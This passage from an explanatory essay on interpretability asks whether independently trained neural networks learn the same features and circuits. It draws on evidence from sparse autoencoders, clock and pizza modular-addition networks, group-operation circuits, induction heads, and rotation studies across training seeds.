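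| What changed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoder's seed | 0.81 |
| The language model's seed | 0.76 |
| The language model's architecture | 0.74 |

The last row compares Pythia, a Transformer like most language models, with Mamba, which carries a running state from one token to the next instead of looking back at earlier tokens directly. A perfect match would score 1. Most of the shortfall appears even when both autoencoders are trained on the same model, and switching to a different architecture lowers the score by only another 0.07. The team found almost no similarity when they compared the neurons of Pythia and Mamba directly, even though the two models' features look much alike.

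The averages partly reflect how easy it is to match simple features. The closest pairs usually responded to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, while more complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two complex features may share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Both models were also small, and they were trained on the same text, so the experiment doesn't show how much different training data would matter.

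Later work suggests why autoencoders disagree. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features in a run reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and predict the next token. Many unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

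Although the unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. The runs seem to describe that region in different coordinates, as two people would if they drew different axes on the same map. When the researchers repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2, the stable features largely disappeared, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A feature's reappearance in a second run is therefore stronger evidence that it is real than a plausible description is.

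Some disagreement also comes from training the autoencoder on too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features strictly matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Yet 5 million tokens were enough to reconstruct the model's activity fairly well, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same features. More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

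### Whole representations

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that networks' whole representations, meaning which inputs each model treats as similar, converge on a shared model of reality as the networks improve. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of their main results, that language models that perform better have representations more like those of vision models.

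According to Simon and colleagues, Gröger and co-authors found in 2026 that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured. In the Gemma comparison by Lan and colleagues, the same two layers scored 0.70 on one measure but only 0.195 on another, which compares the distances between features. Both scores were far above chance, but the models look much less alike on the second measure. Even a high score on every measure would not establish that the features match, since two networks can group the same pictures together for different reasons.

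### Mice and Halle Berry

A brain differs from a language model much more than a second language model does. In 2020, the high-low frequency detector was the candidate for a feature found first in artificial networks and then in a brain.

Three years later, Zhiwei Ding and colleagues described something similar in *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*. They fitted a neural network to recordings from mouse neurons, used it to design images that should excite each neuron, and tested the images on mice. Some neurons responded differently to two sides of their part of the visual field. On one side they responded to a texture regardless of its exact position, and on the other they responded only to a fixed pattern. The dividing line tended to follow object edges where the fineness of detail changed.

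Such neurons could help to find the edges of objects, as high-low frequency detectors do. The match is inexact because the detectors in InceptionV1 do not need a fixed pattern on either side. The study also described what the neurons respond to, but not their wiring in the mouse brain. The finding is a good sign for universality, but it does not meet the test Olah and his co-authors set.

The other well-known parallel is with neurons in the human brain. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. In 2021 a team that included Olah found comparable neurons in CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One responded to Spider-Man in photographs and drawings, and to the word "spider".

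In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Olah cited both parallels. He concluded that gradient descent seems to find natural ways of dividing up the world that many different systems converge on. On this view, the concept of a dog is more than a quirk of human thinking.

The CLIP example is weaker evidence for universality than the mouse neurons are. CLIP learned from human-written captions, which constantly pair faces with names, so a neuron that links the two is close to what its training rewards. Training an image classifier doesn't reward a high-low frequency detector so directly.

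In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object to the wider comparison between networks and human vision. Much of the evidence for it comes from networks whose activity predicts brain responses to a set of images. They argue that a network can do this using quite different features that happen to correlate with the ones people use, such as texture instead of shape. They want experiments that vary one property at a time, and argue that networks fail to reproduce many findings from psychology in such tests. Simon and colleagues accept that the extent of the correspondence is controversial. The objection applies most strongly to overall prediction scores and less to the mouse study, in which researchers designed images for particular neurons and tested them on living animals.

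## Do independently trained networks learn the same circuits?

Olah finds recurring circuits more remarkable than recurring features. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared networks to animals, which have very similar anatomies. He said that even with different training data and a different design, a network is "literally learning the same weights, connecting the same neurons together".

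Olah was talking mainly about image models, and the claim needs some interpretation because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers have to match the neurons in one network to those in the other before they can compare the weights connecting them.

Two networks can learn the same features without learning the same circuits. A circuit is the computation that produces a feature, and two networks can compute the same feature from the same inputs in different ways. To compare circuits, researchers have to reconstruct the computation in both networks, which they can rarely do for large models. Much of the evidence therefore comes from small networks trained on arithmetic.

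### Two ways to add on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Small networks trained on this task often place the numbers around a circle, and there are at least two ways to compute the answer from this arrangement.

The "clock" method adds angles. Each hour is 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock.

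The "pizza" method averages the two points instead. On a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between 5 and 9 is 0.5 from the centre, in the direction 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock again. The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. For 1 + 1, the average points to 30°, directly opposite 210°, and doubling 30° also gives 60°.

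The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, because their average is the exact centre, which has no direction to double. For example, 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

A network using either method gives every candidate answer c a score and picks the highest:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

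Here a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the pizza score is the average's distance from the centre, which shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite positions.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported both methods in networks trained to add modulo 59. Earlier work had found the clock method in a standard Transformer. Zhong and colleagues compared such a network with one whose attention was fixed to give the two inputs equal weight. The clock method adds angles, which requires multiplying the inputs' coordinates, and learned attention can do this. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that cut off at zero. When the researchers isolated one of the circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs,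 and the clock formula about 75%.

The same network had several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle could be closer together on another. It answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues then gradually increased the strength of attention and found that networks switched sharply from the pizza method to the clock method. Wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Many networks used neither method cleanly. Only about a third of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for having circles, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

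### Does the pizza network really differ from the clock network?

This looked like a clear counterexample to universality, because networks with nearly identical designs had learned two different algorithms for the same task. An overlapping group of researchers disputes it in two later papers.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. On this account, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers in its own way, and together the groups leave only one.

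In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared the clock and the pizza in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They grouped each network's neurons by frequency (the spacing of the numbers around one circle) and plotted each group's activity for every pair of inputs. The points should form a ring, with one position for each answer, if the network has already added the angles, and fill a disc if it has averaged the inputs. The plots showed a disc for both kinds of network, including a "clock" network that Zhong's team had published.

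Their explanation starts from the input to a single neuron in the first layer, which is approximately

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are shifts that the neuron learns for each input. If the two shifts are equal throughout the group, the activity forms a disc. If they are independent, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each input. The team found a torus in a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Flattening the torus in a particular way produces the disc, so the researchers regard both as versions of one shape.

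They also trained 703 networks of each design and compared where the neurons responded most strongly. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the networks with fixed and learned attention differed from each other by only 0.02 to 0.03. Both differed from the side-by-side design by 0.17 to 0.21.

This is good evidence that the clock and pizza networks are much more alike than they seemed, at least in their first layer, but not that they are identical. The two kinds of network still differed by 0.78 on one of Zhong's original measures, which tests whether the two inputs affect the output symmetrically. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grade this as a very strong difference. They also found that some neurons in the learned-attention networks respond partly to the sum itself, as the clock method would require.

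The reply's broader claim, that every design it studied computes the same map from a torus to a circle, is weaker than it sounds. Two inputs that each lie on a circle together form a torus, and the answer lies on a circle, so any network that solves the problem this way has to compute that map. The designs still differ in the steps they use to compute it. The reply therefore supports weak universality for this task but not Olah's stronger wording, and it doesn't explain the networks that have no circles.

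### A fixed menu and a variable order

Addition on a dial is one example of a group, a set of reversible operations that can follow one another. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where the task is to predict the single reordering that has the same effect as two in succession. *A Toy Model of Universality* studied seven groups of various kinds and proposed one algorithm for all of them. The network represents each operation as a matrix M, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and scores each candidate c by

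trace(M(a) · M(b) · M(c)⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the three matrices cancel out, which makes the trace as large as possible. On a dial, the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock score.

Mathematicians can list every basic family of matrices that can represent a given group. The group of reorderings of five objects has six, not counting a trivial one. The simplest records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and another uses four-by-four matrices. Of 50 networks that differed only in their random seed, most learned two families, usually these two. Some learned others or more than two, and none learned the largest. The order in which networks learned the families also varied, although the even-or-odd family consistently came early.

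The researchers had expected networks to prefer simpler families, but found only a rough tendency to do so. Networks also favoured one four-by-four family over another that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. A periodic table of circuits is possible here because the list of families is finite and known in advance, but it would not show which families a particular network had used.

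Even this result depends on a disputed description of the algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the experiment for five and six objects and found a different algorithm. According to the paper, the neurons sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that put object 1 in position 5, rather than multiplying matrices. A typical neuron fires when a particular object is definitely not in a particular position. Five objects have 25 combinations of object and position, and knowing which hold is enough to identify any reordering.

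Both teams supported their accounts with experiments. In the earlier paper, Chughtai's team replaced the relevant neuron activity with exact matrix products and found that the network's error fell by 70%. Stander and colleagues tested their account with causal experiments, and concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even in such a simple setting. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later described yet another circuit in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, and used mathematical proofs to check their account.

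If researchers cannot agree on what a network with one hidden layer computes, any claim that two networks compute the same thing is provisional. Finding one description that fits every network does not settle the question, because a wrong description could fit them all.

### Induction heads

The best-known recurring circuit in language models continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Vera Lindqvist" and "Vera" appears again, the circuit raises the probability that "Lindqvist" comes next. In the simplest version, an attention head in one layer marks each word with the word before it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, finds a word marked "Vera" and copies it. The circuit works for names that never appeared in training because the rule does not depend on the particular words.

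*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which Olah co-wrote, argued that induction heads play a major role in large models as well as small ones, and that they do more than literal copying. More recent experiments support their importance in models of moderate size. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in three models that had to learn artificial sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

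Findings by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, partly explain why the circuit keeps appearing. They found that the weights behind an induction head have a fairly simple structure. For a minimal task and a modified Transformer, they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and in experiments just three of these accounted for the circuit's appearance. If training is this constrained, separate runs are likely to learn the same circuit. The proof does not cover the training of a full language model.

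However, researchers mostly recognise induction heads by what they do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* says that earlier work had been vague about the definition and had used the name for behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Finding an induction head in every model is therefore strong evidence that the function recurs, but weaker evidence that the models implement it with the same circuit, unless someone also traces the weights.

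Wang and colleagues, who compared features in Pythia and Mamba, also found induction circuits in Mamba that are similar in structure to those in Transformers. Unlike Transformers, Mamba writes information about a word into its running state one position late, when it processes the next word. Mamba has no attention heads, so the two architectures cannot have the same weights, which makes this a good example of an analogous circuit in Olah's original sense.

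### What would make two circuits "the same"?

Two networks with the same architecture can behave alike even if their weights are very different. For example, a language model's residual stream has no natural set of axes. If someone rotated the whole space and made matching adjustments to every weight that reads from it or writes to it, almost all of those weights would change, but the output would not, apart from a complication about how models rescale the stream.

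McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested whether separate training runs differ in this way. McCann studied a 104,000-parameter model trained to match brackets and nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed and used it to reconstruct another seed's activity. In most of the inner layers, the reconstruction was less accurate than always guessing the average activity. McCann then used a single batch of data to find the rotation that best aligned the two seeds. With this rotation applied, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variation in Pythia's activity. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

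Good reconstruction is a lenient test of whether features match, though. In the bracket model, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activity. A stricter test compares when individual features fire. In Pythia, the average correlation between seeds rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, a clear improvement but far from a match.

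Another result is hard to reconcile with the theory. McCann trained autoencoders on different seeds and found that about 98% of the directions they use to write features closely matched before any rotation. McCann argues that only the part of the autoencoder that detects features is misaligned. That explanation seems incomplete, because a random rotation of the whole space should also disturb the directions used to write features.

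The evidence for shared circuits is weaker still. In the bracket model, weights from different seeds did not match even after McCann searched for the best alignment. The remaining error was about 280 times the limit set in advance. A component's importance in one seed correlated with its importance in another at only 0.52 to 0.69, against a target of 0.99.

These results contradict "the same weights" as a general statement about language models, but they are compatible with "analogous features", because rotating a space preserves the relations between its directions. The circuits may also be analogous, since different weights can carry out the same computation and McCann's tests could not rule that out. The rotations don't refute what Olah saw in image models either. The neurons he compared each cut off at zero separately, so rotating them freely would change the network's output.

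One independent researcher did the study, and its largest model is tiny by current standards. In a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the account would be refuted if rotation failed to improve the reconstruction for a pair of models with more than ten billion parameters.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work in the same way without first describing how either works. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two models, they make a variant of the first by altering parts that do not matter for the task, so the variant should still work in the same way. They then check whether the variant's internal activity is closer to the original or to the second model. If both models use the same method, each should be closer about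 half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the original is always closer, the score is 0. The comparison allows for rotation, so it would not count McCann's seeds as different merely because their axes differ.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks they built by hand to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sorted the list and others counted. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against one another on average, but only 0.01 against counting methods.

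They then tested language models on a task that earlier researchers had studied closely. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should supply "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of many sizes share another. The new scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This is a clear case of language models doing the same task with different circuits, and it shows that a circuit can persist across sizes within one family without being universal. The method depends on earlier circuit research to identify which parts are safe to alter.

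The question is hard to answer partly because "the same circuit" can mean several things. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) separated three of these meanings in two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 programming concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as a loop, Wilam collected the neurons that were active in every example, then removed those that were also active when the keyword appeared without its usual function, for instance in a comment. The remaining neurons seem to respond to the concept and not just the word.

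Concepts with more neurons of their own in one model tended to have more in the other, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share of concept-specific neurons peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek, for both programming languages. For some simple Python keywords, the number of active neurons jumped in Qwen's second and third layers but stayed close to zero in DeepSeek until about layer 10. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for where or how they process it.

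Wilam compared only two models and so cannot tell whether the differences between them come from the training data, the design or chance. Wilam also counted a neuron as active if its output exceeded a fixed size, so models whose outputs differ in scale could seem less alike than they are. Wilam uses "circuit" for a set of active neurons, without tracing the weights between them. The agreement on concepts is therefore closer to evidence for shared features than for shared circuits in Olah's sense.
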